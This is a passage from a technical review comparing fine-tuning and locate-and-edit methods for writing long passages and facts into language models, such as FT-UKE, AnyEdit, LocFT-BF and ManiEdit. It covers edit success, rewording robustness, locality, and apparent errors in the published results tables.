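| All | Query, value, down-projection | 2.82 | 84.56 | 100.00 |

The choice of loss makes the clearest difference. With everything else the same, training one down-projection with the loss on all the tokens instead of a single token raises the overall score from 37.55 to 85.09. The unedited model scores 68.08, so training with the single-token loss is worse than not editing the model.

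Training all layers with the restricted loss gives an edit success between 3.25 and 3.36, close to the 2.56 that Deng and colleagues measured for FT-A in an older model. They describe FT-A and FT-L only by the layers trained, but the similarly low scores suggest that both used the restricted loss.

The effect of layer choice is harder to interpret. Training the down-projections of all layers on the full loss gives an edit success of only 18.35, even though one of those matrices reaches 100 when trained alone. The learning rate is a likely cause. Xiong and colleagues list a single rate for direct fine-tuning, 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is roughly 50 times the rates commonly used to train whole models. An optimiser such as Adam moves each weight by about the learning rate at each step, so 25 steps could shift a weight by as much as 0.0125, about the size of a typical weight in such a model. The model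 may still work after changes this large in one layer, but not in all 32. The experiment therefore shows that training all layers fails at this learning rate, but not that it fails in general.

The last row of the table is also suspicious. According to that row, adding the query and value matrices to the failing all-layer setting restores edit success to 100. But all eight scores in the row are within 0.3 points of those for the query and value matrices of a single layer, so one of the two rows may be mislabeled.

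Within one layer, the choice of matrices matters little. The three settings are less than two points apart, and the down-projection beats the query and value matrices by only 0.58 points. That is weak evidence that the down-projection is the best component, but enough to make it a reasonable default.

With AdaLoRA, by contrast, Xiong and colleagues got their best overall score, 86.61, by putting adapters on all four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) in every layer. With adapters on the query matrices alone, the model still recited the passage perfectly, but its ROUGE-L on reworded questions fell from 75.18 to 23.49. Adapters on all four matrices of a single layer gave similar scores, 99.17 on the original question and 23.41 on the reworded one.

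AdaLoRA may need more layers because its adapters are small. They had a rank of 8, which gives about 7 million trainable parameters across the four attention matrices of all 32 layers, compared with 59 million in one down-projection. They were trained at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻³, ten times the rate for direct fine-tuning.

The results table lists every AdaLoRA run as using the final prediction token, but according to the method description, AdaLoRA trains on all tokens. The label is probably wrong, because a loss on that token alone could hardly teach a model to recite whole passages perfectly.

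### A copied row in the template results

The chat template also seems to help, but the evidence comes only from AdaLoRA. Without the template, AdaLoRA's overall score falls from 86.61 to 71.24. Most of the loss is on reworded questions, where embedding similarity falls from 82.64 to 48.40. Xiong and colleagues suggest that without the template, the input no longer matches the format the model learned in instruction training.

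Xiong and colleagues report that the template raises the overall ROUGE-L of direct fine-tuning from 43.22 to 71.34. The lower figure can't be right. All eight numbers in the "without template" row are identical to those for AlphaEdit in the main results table, which are for a different model (Qwen2.5-7B) and a different test set (UnKEBench-Loc). The same row appears in both the June 2025 preprint and the version published that December. The comparison therefore isn't evidence of what the template does for direct fine-tuning.

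### The recipe

Xiong and colleagues call their preferred setting FT-UKE. To write one passage into the model, they format the question with the chat template, compute the loss on all the passage's tokens, and train only the down-projection of one middle layer for 25 steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴. FT-UKE is essentially FT-M with a chat template, so most of the method was available before anyone published results on UnKEBench.

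FT-UKE is a form of localized fine-tuning that changes less than 1% of the model's weights. In Llama-3-8B, UnKE trains nearly four times as many. Even so, models edited with FT-UKE recite passages about as well as those edited with UnKE or AnyEdit, and they answer reworded questions better.

The recipe always stops after 25 steps, so a 400-token passage gets as many steps as a 70-token one, although the model has more to learn. Xiong and colleagues didn't vary the number of steps or the learning rate in the four-factor study. For longer passages, it would make sense to train until the loss is low enough or the model can recite the text.

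The training target also needs an end-of-sequence token, which signals the model to stop writing. Yang and colleagues point out that earlier editing code left this token out, which often led to irrelevant text after a correct answer. They added it to the targets for every method they tested. A model that recites all 130 tokens of a passage and then keeps going loses precision in ROUGE-L, even though it has learned the whole text.

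### Many edits: one after another or all together

The restricted loss explains failures on single passages. Yang and colleagues found a second problem, which arises only when a model has to keep many edits. Editing code usually does what they call depth-first training, where it trains on one edit until the model has learned it, then moves on to the next and never returns. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first. It goes through the whole set repeatedly and makes a little progress on every item in each pass, or epoch.

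An example with two weights shows why the order matters. Let the model's output be $w \cdot k$. Edit A requires an output of 1 for the key $(1, 0)$, and edit B requires −1 for the key $(0.8, 0.6)$. Starting from zero, training on A gives $w = (1, 0)$. Training on B then moves $w$ along B's key until B is right, which happens at

$$w = (1, 0) - 1.8\,(0.8, 0.6) = (-0.44, -1.08)$$

After a single pass, the output for A is −0.44 instead of 1, even though $w = (1, -3)$ satisfies both edits. Each further pass over A and then B shrinks the error on A by 36%, so repeated passes approach this solution.

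To test this in real models, Yang and colleagues used 1,000 short facts from ZsRE, a set of questions with answers of a few words. They kept the batch size at 1 and changed only the order of training. In Llama-3-8B, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Method | Original question, depth-first → breadth-first | Reworded question, depth-first → breadth-first |
|---|---|---|
| FT-L | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.1 |
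| FT-M | 75.3 → 99.7 | 67.2 → 91.8 |
| AdaLoRA | 3.8 → 90.5 | 3.3 → 69.7 |
| RoseLoRA | 0.3 → 1.0 | 0.0 → 0.7 |

FT-L stays at zero in either order, which supports the view that its loss function is the problem. Yang and colleagues think RoseLoRA, an adapter method that changes only a sparse set of weights, has too little capacity to learn the facts.

They also divided the 1,000 facts into five groups and tracked each group during training with FT-M. At the end of depth-first training, the model recalled 51% of the first group, 71% of the second, 76% of the third, 86% of the fourth and 96% of the last. This pattern would be expected if later edits overwrite earlier ones. After five epochs of breadth-first training, the model recalled between 97% and 99% of every group.

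Breadth-first training still weakened the model's other abilities. After the 1,000 edits with FT-M, the model averaged 39.30 on general benchmarks, compared with 28.30 after depth-first training and 57.26 before any editing. Averaging the gradients of several edits before each step (mini-batching), instead of updating on one edit at a time, recovered much of the loss, probably because quirks of individual examples partly cancel out. Larger batches somewhat reduced accuracy on reworded questions.

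None of this explains FT-L's results on UnKEBench, where researchers restored the original weights after each passage, so there were no earlier edits to overwrite. Even a single passage is a kind of batch, because each step of full-loss training combines the gradients from all the passage's tokens.

Breadth-first training also changes the task, because it returns to earlier edits. A sequential editor such as AlphaEdit can add a new fact without the text of the old ones. Yang and colleagues propose adding each new edit to the stored set and training again, or collecting requests and updating in small groups. That is practical if someone keeps the old edits, but a comparison with methods that process each edit once partly measures the benefit of revisiting edits.

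### Where to train

FT-M's layer choice came from locate-and-edit research. Yang and colleagues tested that choice by fine-tuning each of 160 locations in Llama-3-8B separately. In each of the 32 layers, they tried the full layer, the attention block, the feed-forward block, the up-projection, and the down-projection. They ran similar searches in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, each time with 1,000 ZsRE facts.

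The model could learn the facts through training at almost any location. Accuracy on reworded questions depended more on the location, with a peak around layers 3 to 8 and a smaller one around layers 20 to 25. Training a whole layer or feed-forward block improved this accuracy, but training a single matrix did less damage to general abilities. Training later layers also did less damage than training early ones.

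Yang and colleagues prioritized general abilities, reasoning that more varied training data can improve performance on rewordings later. They chose the down-projection in layer 22 for Llama-3-8B, all of layer 23 for Mistral-7B, and the down-projection in layer 6 for Qwen2.5-7B. For models on which no search has been run, they recommend a down-projection in the later layers.

This is compatible with UnKE's better results at early layers, because fine-tuning can change the output at every token and depends less on the layers above. The search used answers of only a few words, so it's unclear whether layer 22 would also suit a 130-token passage.

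### Scaling to 100,000 short facts

Yang and colleagues combined epochs, mini-batches and the selected locations in a method called LocFT-BF. After 3,000 ZsRE edits with LocFT-BF, Llama-3-8B answered 98.97% of the original questions correctly, compared with 66.67% for the next best method and 64.50% for AlphaEdit. LocFT-BF left the model's benchmark average almost unchanged, at 57.04. The models had to generate the answers unaided, so teacher forcing did not inflate these figures.

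The edited model answered reworded questions less reliably. CounterFact "rewords" a question by putting irrelevant text in front of it, and Qwen2.5-7B edited with LocFT-BF answered only 11.77% of these correctly. MEMIT, which trains with random openings, scored 40.90%. When Yang and colleagues added five random openings to each training question, LocFT-BF's score rose to 44.90% and stayed near-perfect on the original questions, so much of MEMIT's advantage here came from its training examples.

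After 100,000 ZsRE edits with LocFT-BF, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B still answered nearly all the original questions correctly and kept their general abilities, though their accuracy on reworded questions declined. Models edited with the two strongest competing methods lost general abilities sharply after 20,000 edits.

A full search of locations would have taken too much compute for larger Qwen2.5 models, so Yang and colleagues reused layer 6 or chose the layer at the same relative depth, which is layer 19 of 80 in the 72-billion-weight model. With 1,000 edits, success on the original questions was between 98.6% and 99.5% at every size. With 100,000 edits in the 72B model, success was 99.80% on the original questions and 57.60% on reworded ones, and the benchmark average fell from 64.84 to 62.54.

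All these results are for short facts. If the average answer has four tokens, 100,000 answers contain about as much text as 3,000 passages the length of Strachey's. But reciting a passage requires 130 correct tokens in a row, compared with only a few for a short answer. The experiments strongly support training on many edits together, but they don't show how many passages one matrix can hold.

### Training every weight

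The success of FT-UKE is weak evidence about full-parameter fine-tuning, which Xiong and colleagues did not test. Among the passage experiments, FT-A is the closest to full-parameter fine-tuning, but it probably used the restricted loss, so its score of 2.56 doesn't show how well full-parameter fine-tuning would work either.

Yang and colleagues did try full-parameter fine-tuning on short facts. They excluded it from their search of locations because of poor performance and damage to general abilities. The results in their appendix are more mixed. After 3,000 ZsRE edits, they compared it with LocFT-BF in the same training software:

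| Model | Reworded questions, LocFT-BF → all weights | Benchmark average, unedited | Benchmark average, LocFT-BF → all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 79.10 → 87.57 | 57.26 | 56.03 → 40.44 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.43 → 87.40 | 44.82 | 41.38 → 16.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.67 → 84.73 | 58.52 | 60.83 → 59.05 |

Full-parameter fine-tuning learned the facts well and handled reworded questions better than LocFT-BF in all three models. It did the same on the two other sets of facts that Yang and colleagues tested. But it severely damaged Llama and Mistral. Qwen kept its general abilities after the ZsRE edits, although its average fell to 53.53 after the CounterFact edits. Yang and colleagues conclude that the method is too destructive for practical editing, which is fair for Llama and Mistral but too strong for Qwen.

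The question remains open for a single passage. One passage requires far fewer updates than 3,000 facts, so the damage could be much smaller. Better handling of reworded questions would also be valuable. A fair test would train every weight on the full loss, try several learning rates, and stop as soon as the model could recite the passage.

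## Edit success compared, for one passage and for many

Xiong and colleagues tested FT-UKE against the locate-and-edit methods on the same passages, using Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In the main comparison, they edited one passage at a time. They call the chunked editor AnyEdit, but their settings match AnyEdit*, which trains all of layer 7, so they compared fine-tuning with the stronger version of that method.

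### One passage at a time

Each cell gives the ROUGE-L score for the original question, then for the reworded one:

| Method | UnKEBench, Llama | UnKEBench, Qwen | AKEW CounterFact, Llama | AKEW CounterFact, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 23.67 / 23.52 | 25.88 / 24.02 | 15.74 / 5.52 | 18.24 / 17.29 |
| MEMIT | 29.83 / 28.53 | 38.21 / 34.19 | 31.36 / 15.89 | 39.03 / 25.69 |
| ROME | 45.22 / 42.36 | 52.34 / 45.36 | 49.68 / 26.34 | 50.57 / 31.53 |
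| UnKE | 93.32 / 79.28 | 90.49 / 51.29 | 97.97 / 34.14 | 90.55 / 29.14 |
| AnyEdit* | 99.48 / 77.62 | 96.99 / 51.33 | 99.99 / 43.33 | 97.59 / 31.90 |
| AdaLoRA | 93.93 / 71.89 | 99.89 / 94.27 | 100.00 / 75.18 | 100.00 / 60.77 |
| FT-UKE | 99.97 / 97.07 | 99.89 / 97.04 | 99.99 / 65.51 | 99.95 / 71.14 |

On the original questions, the best methods are too close to rank. AnyEdit* and FT-UKE both reproduce the UnKEBench passages almost perfectly in Llama. When the questions are reworded, FT-UKE loses 3 points, compared with 22 for AnyEdit*. In Qwen, FT-UKE is 46 points ahead on reworded questions.

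ROME does much better here than in the AnyEdit developers' test, where it scored 23.74 on UnKEBench in Llama. Xiong and colleagues took their ROME settings from EasyEdit, which may explain the difference. ROME now beats MEMIT by 15 points, as expected if MEMIT does worse partly because its formula delivers only a fraction of δ. Models edited with ROME are still far from reciting whole passages.

AdaLoRA is less consistent than FT-UKE. It does better on reworded questions only for the AKEW passages in Llama, the combination Xiong and colleagues used to choose both methods' settings. That choice could also inflate FT-UKE's AKEW scores in Llama, but not its scores on UnKEBench or in Qwen, where its lead over AnyEdit* is about as large or larger.

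### Why reworded AKEW questions are so hard

Every method scores much lower on the reworded AKEW questions, probably in part because of the test itself. Even the unedited Llama falls from 15.74 to 5.52. CounterFact's rewordings add irrelevant text before the prompt, and AKEW seems to reuse them. If so, the paraphrase score partly measures whether the model can ignore irrelevant text.

Many of these questions also have an odd expected answer. In one example from Xiong and colleagues, the question asks for the twin city of Wellington, and the expected answer is a passage that opens with the industrial heritage and cultural scene of Sheffield. A model that answers "Sheffield" has learned the new fact, but against a passage of 74 words, the AKEW average, that answer has a ROUGE-L $F_1$ of only $2/75$, or about 3 out of 100.

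### Scores that did not replicate

Xiong and colleagues reprint the scores that AnyEdit's developers had published for UnKE and AnyEdit*. On AKEW, their own scores are within about two points of the published ones, but on reworded UnKEBench questions some of the differences are large:

| Method and model | Published by AnyEdit's developers | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| UnKE, Llama-3-8B | 78.42 | 79.28 |
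| AnyEdit*, Llama-3-8B | 85.75 | 77.62 |
| UnKE, Qwen2.5-7B | 67.00 | 51.29 |
| AnyEdit*, Qwen2.5-7B | 82.60 | 51.33 |

In the rerun, chunking no longer improves UnKE's paraphrase score. It lowers the score slightly in Llama and makes no difference in Qwen. Su and colleagues also got about 51 when they reran AnyEdit* in Qwen, so the lower figure is probably closer to what other users will get. FT-UKE scores higher than AnyEdit* whichever set of figures is used.

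### Why fine-tuning may cope better with rewording

No experiment shows why FT-UKE does better, but the methods differ in two ways that could explain it. In UnKE, the hidden state at the end of the question has to produce the whole passage, and in AnyEdit* it has to produce up to 40 tokens. Fine-tuning can change the output at every token, so the question only has to trigger the first few words, and the earlier words of the passage can then cue the later ones.

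The other difference is that FT-UKE's loss has no preservation term. UnKE itself did better on reworded questions without its ordinary-text term, so FT-UKE may generalise better partly because nothing stops the edit from spreading to similar inputs. That could also reduce locality. Adding UnKE's ordinary-text term to FT-UKE would show how much of the advantage remains when both methods protect the same outputs.

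### Longer and more varied text

Tian and colleagues, who developed AnyEdit++, also ran FT-UKE on the longer and more varied passages of EditEverything. FT-UKE's average BLEU score was 99.90 in Llama-3.1-8B and 99.52 in Qwen2.5-7B, while AnyEdit++ scored 75.00 and 85.33.

The gap was widest on the invented poems, where FT-UKE scored 100.00 in Llama and AnyEdit++ scored 50.21. The next word in a poem is hard for a model to guess, so a high score there is good evidence that training wrote the text into the weights.

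Tian and colleagues present FT-UKE separately from their main comparison, to test whether their surprisal-based cuts also help fine-tuning. Adding the cuts raised the average BLEU score by 0.05 points in each model, and in Qwen the score for poems fell from 100.00 to 98.60. FT-UKE had almost no room to improve, so this test can't establish whether the cuts are useful. It is also unclear what the cuts would do, since the original FT-UKE recipe trains on the whole passage without dividing it.

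The comparison with AnyEdit++ covers only recitation in response to the original question, because Tian and colleagues report neither paraphrase scores nor locality for EditEverything. They also built AnyEdit++ on MEMIT's closed-form update. Whole-layer training brought AnyEdit close to perfect recitation on UnKEBench, so a whole-layer version of AnyEdit++ might come much closer to FT-UKE.

The settings may also have reduced AnyEdit++'s success. Its search for each δ ran for at most 20 steps, capped the norm of δ at three times that of the original state, and penalized the size of δ with a weight of 0.5. The standard AnyEdit settings allow 25 steps and a norm up to four times the original, with a penalty weight of only 0.001. A smaller δ is less likely to make the model produce an improbable text.

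For still longer texts, there is no comparison with fine-tuning, because Tian and colleagues tested only AnyEdit and AnyEdit++ on QwQ-Edit, their set of long worked solutions to maths problems.

### Up to 100 passages in one update

Xiong and colleagues also tested batches of 10, 50 and 100 passages, using only the AKEW CounterFact passages and Llama-3-8B. These are the edit success scores, with embedding similarity first and ROUGE-L second:

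| Method | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages | 100 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-UKE | 100.00 / 99.99 | 99.90 / 99.76 | 99.91 / 99.72 | 99.96 / 99.73 |
| UnKE | 99.56 / 97.97 | 99.61 / 98.31 | 99.57 / 97.90 | 92.54 / 75.38 |
| AnyEdit* | 99.99 / 99.99 | 99.86 / 99.78 | 75.44 / 48.76 | 71.33 / 45.34 |
| AdaLoRA | 100.00 / 100.00 | 90.17 / 67.61 | 77.74 / 47.43 | 42.96 / 23.50 |
| MEMIT | 76.40 / 31.36 | 54.15 / 14.23 | 67.89 / 18.51 | 68.27 / 18.69 |

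After FT-UKE writes 100 passages into one matrix, the model still recites them almost perfectly. UnKE's embedding similarity declines only slightly, to 92.54, but its ROUGE-L falls by more than 22 points. The unedited model has an embedding similarity of 64.03. AnyEdit* scores only 7 points higher than that, and AdaLoRA scores 21 points lower, so AdaLoRA has damaged the model's ability to answer these questions.

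Scores on reworded questions fall for every method:

| Method | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages | 100 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-UKE | 74.89 / 65.51 | 75.53 / 63.03 | 68.74 / 50.27 | 68.24 / 49.16 |
| UnKE | 60.33 / 34.14 | 57.27 / 32.69 | 54.70 / 28.51 | 53.15 / 25.58 |
| AnyEdit* | 62.72 / 43.33 | 56.75 / 39.02 | 51.10 / 31.84 | 50.51 / 31.40 |
| AdaLoRA | 82.64 / 75.18 | 53.60 / 26.52 | 52.05 / 29.10 | 31.12 / 18.04 |
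| MEMIT | 47.81 / 15.89 | 40.18 / 12.21 | 43.44 / 13.33 | 42.24 / 13.18 |

FT-UKE's ROUGE-L on reworded questions falls by 16 points between 1 and 100 passages, although its recitation hardly changes. As with UnKE in its developers' batches, training on more questions at once may make each answer depend more on the exact wording of its question. Even so, FT-UKE scores higher on reworded questions with 100 passages (49.16) than AnyEdit* does with one (43.33).

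### Why the other methods decline

Xiong and colleagues did not test what causes these declines. The number of target states is a plausible explanation for UnKE and AnyEdit*. UnKE has one target per passage, while AnyEdit* has one per 40-token chunk. An AKEW passage of average length fills two or three chunks, so AnyEdit* has roughly 100 to 150 targets for 50 passages. UnKE reaches 100 targets only with 100 passages. Both methods start to fail at about that number of targets, and both train the same layer for 50 steps.

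A missed target also does more damage in AnyEdit*, because a mistake in one chunk gives the model the wrong context for the next. If more training steps restored the scores, the fixed number of steps would be the problem. Otherwise, the layer might be unable to produce that many targets while preserving its other outputs.

Crosstalk between anchors, which Tian and colleagues analyse, could make this worse. In a batch of 250 anchors, each one can get interference from the other 249. Their bound does not apply directly to AnyEdit*, which uses gradient descent, but a trained layer also has to give different outputs for similar inputs.

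FT-UKE trains directly on the passages instead of matching target vectors, so if the model starts to get one passage wrong, the loss on that passage rises and the next steps can correct it. Training on the whole batch also revisits each passage, much like the breadth-first training that Yang and colleagues found effective for short facts.

AdaLoRA has this advantage too, so something else must explain its collapse. Its adapters are small but probably have enough storage. The 100 passages contain only about 10,000 tokens, or 170,000 bits at 17 bits per token, far less than 7 million trainable numbers could hold. AdaLoRA's high learning rate, applied in every layer, could make training unstable on a varied batch, so the obvious first test is to lower it.

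### Passages written one after another

*ManiEdit*, from September 2026, introduces a locate-and-edit method for sequential editing. It cuts each passage at tokens with high-leverage keys, searches for a δ at each anchor and solves for the change to one down-projection. For the keys $K$ and target values $V^*$ of a new passage, it minimises

$$\lVert (W + \Delta P)K - V^* \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \Delta\, \Sigma^{1/2} \rVert^2, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[k_x k_x^T]$$

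The second term equals $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\lVert \Delta k_x \rVert^2$. Although the paper describes it as preserving the geometry of a manifold, it is the same preservation term that MEMIT uses. The matrix $P$ is the new part. It starts as the identity, and after each edit the method removes the directions of that edit's keys from it. With $R = V^* - WK$, the update is

$$\Delta = R K^T P\,(P K K^T P + \lambda \Sigma)^{-1}$$

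Suppose an earlier edit used the key $(1, 0)$, so $P$ keeps only the second coordinate. If the new key is $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $\lambda\Sigma$ is the identity, the new edit achieves 26% of its intended change and leaves the output for $(1, 0)$ unchanged. Without $P$, it would achieve 50%, but the output for $(1, 0)$ would also shift by 40% of the intended change.

AlphaEdit projects away from the keys of ordinary text, whereas ManiEdit projects away only from the keys of earlier edits, which leaves more directions available for new passages. Its protection of earlier edits is not exact, because in a real model $\Sigma$ mixes the directions that $P$ separates. One test compared how strongly each update formula responds to all earlier keys with how strongly it responds to its own keys. Over 500 UnKEBench passages in Qwen, the median ratio was 9.02 without $P$ and 0.305 with it.

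### Results after 500 edits

The main test in *ManiEdit* writes 500 randomly chosen passages into the model one at a time, or 354 for AKEW's MQuAKE-CF part. These are the ROUGE-L scores in Qwen2.5-7B for the original and reworded questions:

| Method | UnKEBench | AKEW CounterFact | AKEW MQuAKE-CF |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnKE | 8.12 / 10.55 | 9.51 / 10.41 | 18.37 / 17.28 |
| AnyEdit | 15.94 / 15.49 | 13.66 / 13.38 | 15.02 / 16.03 |
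| AnyEdit++ | 13.21 / 13.15 | 22.32 / 21.10 | 30.40 / 23.97 |
| FT-UKE | 21.28 / 20.36 | 21.87 / 15.28 | 34.75 / 29.85 |
| MOSE | 31.72 / 30.87 | 29.67 / 24.54 | 34.87 / 32.47 |
| ManiEdit | 39.43 / 38.07 | 38.17 / 31.45 | 37.96 / 35.08 |

(AnyEdit here combines chunks with AlphaEdit's update. MOSE is a sequential editor that multiplies weight matrices by orthogonal matrices instead of adding a change.)

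ManiEdit is the best of these methods, but its score of 39 is far below what a model would get by reciting the passage. It is only about 10 points above the scores of GRACE and MELO, which keep the original weights and store their edits in added modules. Those two scored 27.96 and 27.53 on the reworded UnKEBench questions, probably because they mostly returned the original model's answers. GRACE beat ManiEdit on the original MQuAKE-CF questions, with 48.33 in Qwen.

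ManiEdit's scores stay relatively stable as edits accumulate. In Llama-3-8B, its ROUGE-L on the original UnKEBench questions fell from 37.30 after 500 edits to 34.99 after 1,000, while MOSE's fell from 31.76 to 20.57. Protecting earlier edits matters more than choosing good anchors. Replacing the projection $P$ with a penalty on changes to earlier outputs lowered the score after 500 edits in Llama to 6.40. Using fixed cuts to choose anchors lowered scores on original questions by an average of 3.83 points across the two models and three test sets.

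### Whether the fine-tuning baseline was fair

FT-UKE is the only baseline in *ManiEdit* that fine-tunes weights directly on the passage, and the paper reports its results only for Qwen. FT-UKE beats UnKE on all three test sets and comes within about 3 points of ManiEdit on the original MQuAKE-CF questions. On UnKEBench, however, it scores below the 25.88 that Xiong and colleagues measured for the unedited model.

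The baseline also departs from the original recipe. It trains the down-projection of layer 27, the last layer in Qwen2.5-7B, for at most 10 steps, while Xiong and colleagues trained a middle layer for 25 steps. Training stops early if the loss falls to 0.1. If this is the average loss per token, as is usual, it is about 20 times the level that would guarantee that the model recites a 130-token passage, though the model might still recite some passages.

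The full recipe might have done better or worse, because more steps would teach each passage better but could also do more damage to the earlier ones. Testing each passage right after its edit, and again at the end, would distinguish poor learning from forgetting. The paper reports only the final scores for FT-UKE, so these scores are weak evidence about how well fine-tuning can work in this setting.

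The test also doesn't allow retraining on the earlier texts, which is how LocFT-BF let models retain up to 100,000 short facts. Applying the same procedure to these 500 passages would test whether it also works for long text, though the editing would no longer be strictly sequential.

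## What happens to unrelated behaviour

An edited model can reproduce the new passage perfectly but answer unrelated questions differently than before. Locate-and-edit methods use explicit constraints on the weight update that are meant to prevent this, while FT-UKE relies on updating few weights for a few steps.

### How each family protects other behaviour

MEMIT, AlphaEdit and UnKE all use a sample of ordinary text to determine what to preserve, so their protection of unrelated behaviour depends on how well the sample represents the rest of the model's knowledge.

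MEMIT's update depends on the sample through the matrix $C$. Suppose most sampled keys lie along $(1, 0)$ and few along $(0, 1)$, so $C$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. Writing δ under the key $(0.6, 0.8)$ then moves the output for $(1, 0)$ by 0.4% of δ, but the output for $(0, 1)$ by 49%. The formula concentrates the change in directions that are rare in the sample, where the keys of specialised subjects may lie. *Moir* (2026) reports severe erosion of specialised knowledge in an OLMo 2 model during sequential CounterFact edits, regardless of the editor's preservation mechanism.

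AlphaEdit's projection also protects less than its guarantee suggests. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured leakage, the size of $\Delta K_0$, which should be zero for the preserved keys $K_0$. Because the null space is only approximate, leakage grew over successive edits and often exceeded MEMIT's. *FisherEdit* (2026) found that the default projection removes only a tiny fraction of directions, and that most of AlphaEdit's robustness comes from its penalty on the size of the update. A stronger projection improved locality but lowered edit success, because some of the removed directions were also needed for the new fact.

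*ManiEdit* includes a similar comparison on passages. Replacing its MEMIT-style penalty with a null-space projection lowered ROUGE-L on the original UnKEBench questions after 500 edits, from 39.43 to 24.12 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 37.30 to 9.13 in Llama-3-8B.

FT-UKE protects unrelated behaviour only by limiting how much it trains, and the number of trained weights clearly matters at its learning rate. When Xiong and colleagues trained the down-projections of all layers instead of one, Llama's locality on the AKEW passages, measured by embedding similarity, fell from 80.38 to 3.67. Mini-batches can also help when fine-tuning writes many texts, as Yang and colleagues found for short facts.

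### Why MMLU shows so little after one edit

Xiong and colleagues ran the older MMLU check, with five questions per passage, alongside their own locality test. For single UnKEBench passages in Llama, the results were:

| Method | MMLU accuracy | Locality, embedding similarity | Locality, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 64.18 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| ROME | 63.66 | 78.49 | 47.90 |
| MEMIT | 63.96 | 83.24 | 60.38 |
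| AlphaEdit | 63.78 | 84.74 | 63.13 |
| UnKE | 63.28 | 82.30 | 53.90 |
| AnyEdit* | 62.56 | 86.24 | 60.24 |
| AdaLoRA | 62.92 | 85.80 | 56.32 |
| FT-UKE | 63.98 | 81.11 | 50.04 |

No method loses more than 1.62 points on MMLU, while ROUGE-L locality falls by 37 to 52 points. The MMLU result comes from five questions for each of 1,000 passages. Those 5,000 answers are enough to detect a drop of one or two points, although Xiong and colleagues worry that so few questions per edit make the result random. The multiple-choice format is a bigger limitation, because an answer changes only if another option scores higher than the original one, whereas a free answer of 100 words can change in many places.

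Results from Deng and colleagues suggest that a model's score on a general exam can barely change even when an edit severely damages its answers to other questions about the same subject. After editing with FT-L, Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to the edited questions had a ROUGE-L of only 7.26, yet its MMLU score fell by just 0.51 points, though the unedited model was already close to guessing on MMLU. Its factual score on unrelated questions fell only from 72.01 to 71.23. In a separate test on short facts, however, the model correctly answered just 5.4% of unrelated questions about the edited fact's subject after FT-L, compared with 96.8% after ROME.

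In the published version of their paper, Xiong and colleagues added full benchmark runs after editing 10 AKEW passages into Llama, one at a time and then in a batch. The average over MMLU, OpenBookQA (science questions) and XNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) was 45.08 before editing. After single edits, it was 45.17 for FT-UKE, 43.64 for AnyEdit* and 42.96 for UnKE. The drop was larger on OpenBookQA alone, from 34.80 before editing to 28.92 for UnKE after single edits and 26.00 for AnyEdit* after the batch. FT-UKE stayed above 33 in both tests.

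Ten passages are a small sample, but these results agree with the MMLU differences in the table. FT-UKE changes the wording of unrelated answers on UnKEBench more than AnyEdit* does, yet its multiple-choice scores drop less, so the two kinds of test evidently measure different things.

### Locality by model and type of document

The ranking of methods also depends on the model and the passages. These are the locality scores in the other three settings, with embedding similarity first and ROUGE-L second:

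| Method | UnKEBench-Loc, Qwen | AKEW-Loc, Llama | AKEW-Loc, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 84.52 / 51.22 | 79.60 / 45.47 | 81.92 / 46.03 |
| MEMIT | 88.12 / 61.92 | 81.98 / 55.73 | 86.56 / 57.87 |
| AlphaEdit | 82.70 / 49.44 | 83.44 / 59.25 | 82.42 / 47.28 |
| UnKE | 82.65 / 51.58 | 77.82 / 43.29 | 80.69 / 45.73 |
| AnyEdit* | 84.36 / 53.06 | 79.24 / 43.33 | 82.22 / 47.37 |
| AdaLoRA | 75.94 / 39.97 | 77.20 / 36.62 | 77.40 / 42.32 |
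| FT-UKE | 79.02 / 41.41 | 80.38 / 48.52 | 76.74 / 38.80 |

AnyEdit* preserves unrelated behaviour better than FT-UKE in three of the four settings, including UnKEBench-Loc in Llama, each time by a little over 5 points of embedding similarity. In the fourth, AKEW-Loc in Llama, FT-UKE is 1.14 points ahead.

FT-UKE's higher overall scores come mainly from reworded questions. On UnKEBench-Loc in Llama, its overall embedding score is 93.37, compared with 92.63 for AnyEdit*. The two methods score almost the same on the original questions, but FT-UKE scores 7.18 points higher on reworded questions and 5.13 points lower on locality. The overall score is the average of these three measures, so the net gain of 2.05 points on the last two accounts for about 0.68 of FT-UKE's 0.74-point lead.

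Xiong and colleagues also break locality down by type of document. For UnKEBench-Loc, the embedding similarities for related documents, random documents and short facts are:

| Method | Llama: related / random / short | Qwen: related / random / short |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 80.61 / 83.23 / 85.88 | 89.11 / 90.94 / 84.33 |
| UnKE | 80.37 / 83.46 / 83.08 | 84.47 / 86.05 / 77.43 |
| AnyEdit* | 83.41 / 86.24 / 89.06 | 86.07 / 87.90 / 79.10 |
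| Fine-tuning | 72.16 / 77.70 / 83.05 | 79.02 / 83.57 / 72.52 |

In Llama, every method reduces performance on related documents the most, and fine-tuning reduces it much more than AnyEdit* does (72.16 compared with 83.41). In Qwen, performance on short facts falls the most.

Fine-tuning (FT-UKE) also changes answers about related documents by 4.6 to 7.0 points more than answers about random ones, across both test sets and both models. For AnyEdit*, the difference ranges from −0.4 to 2.8 points. One would expect this larger gap if FT-UKE's edits spread to similar inputs.

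### An inconsistency in the fine-tuning scores

The three Llama scores for fine-tuning average 77.64, not the 81.11 in the main results. If 77.64 is the correct locality score, FT-UKE's overall embedding score becomes

$$\frac{99.95 + 99.05 + 77.64}{3} = 92.21$$

That is below the 92.63 of AnyEdit*, so FT-UKE would lose its lead on this measure. It would still lead on ROUGE-L. The breakdown gives an average ROUGE-L locality of 52.97 instead of 50.04, which raises FT-UKE's overall ROUGE-L from 82.36 to 83.34, compared with 79.11 for AnyEdit*.

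The same mismatch appears in both the June 2025 preprint by Xiong and colleagues and the version published that December. The locate-and-edit rows for UnKEBench-Loc agree with the main results, so a different way of averaging does not explain the mismatch.
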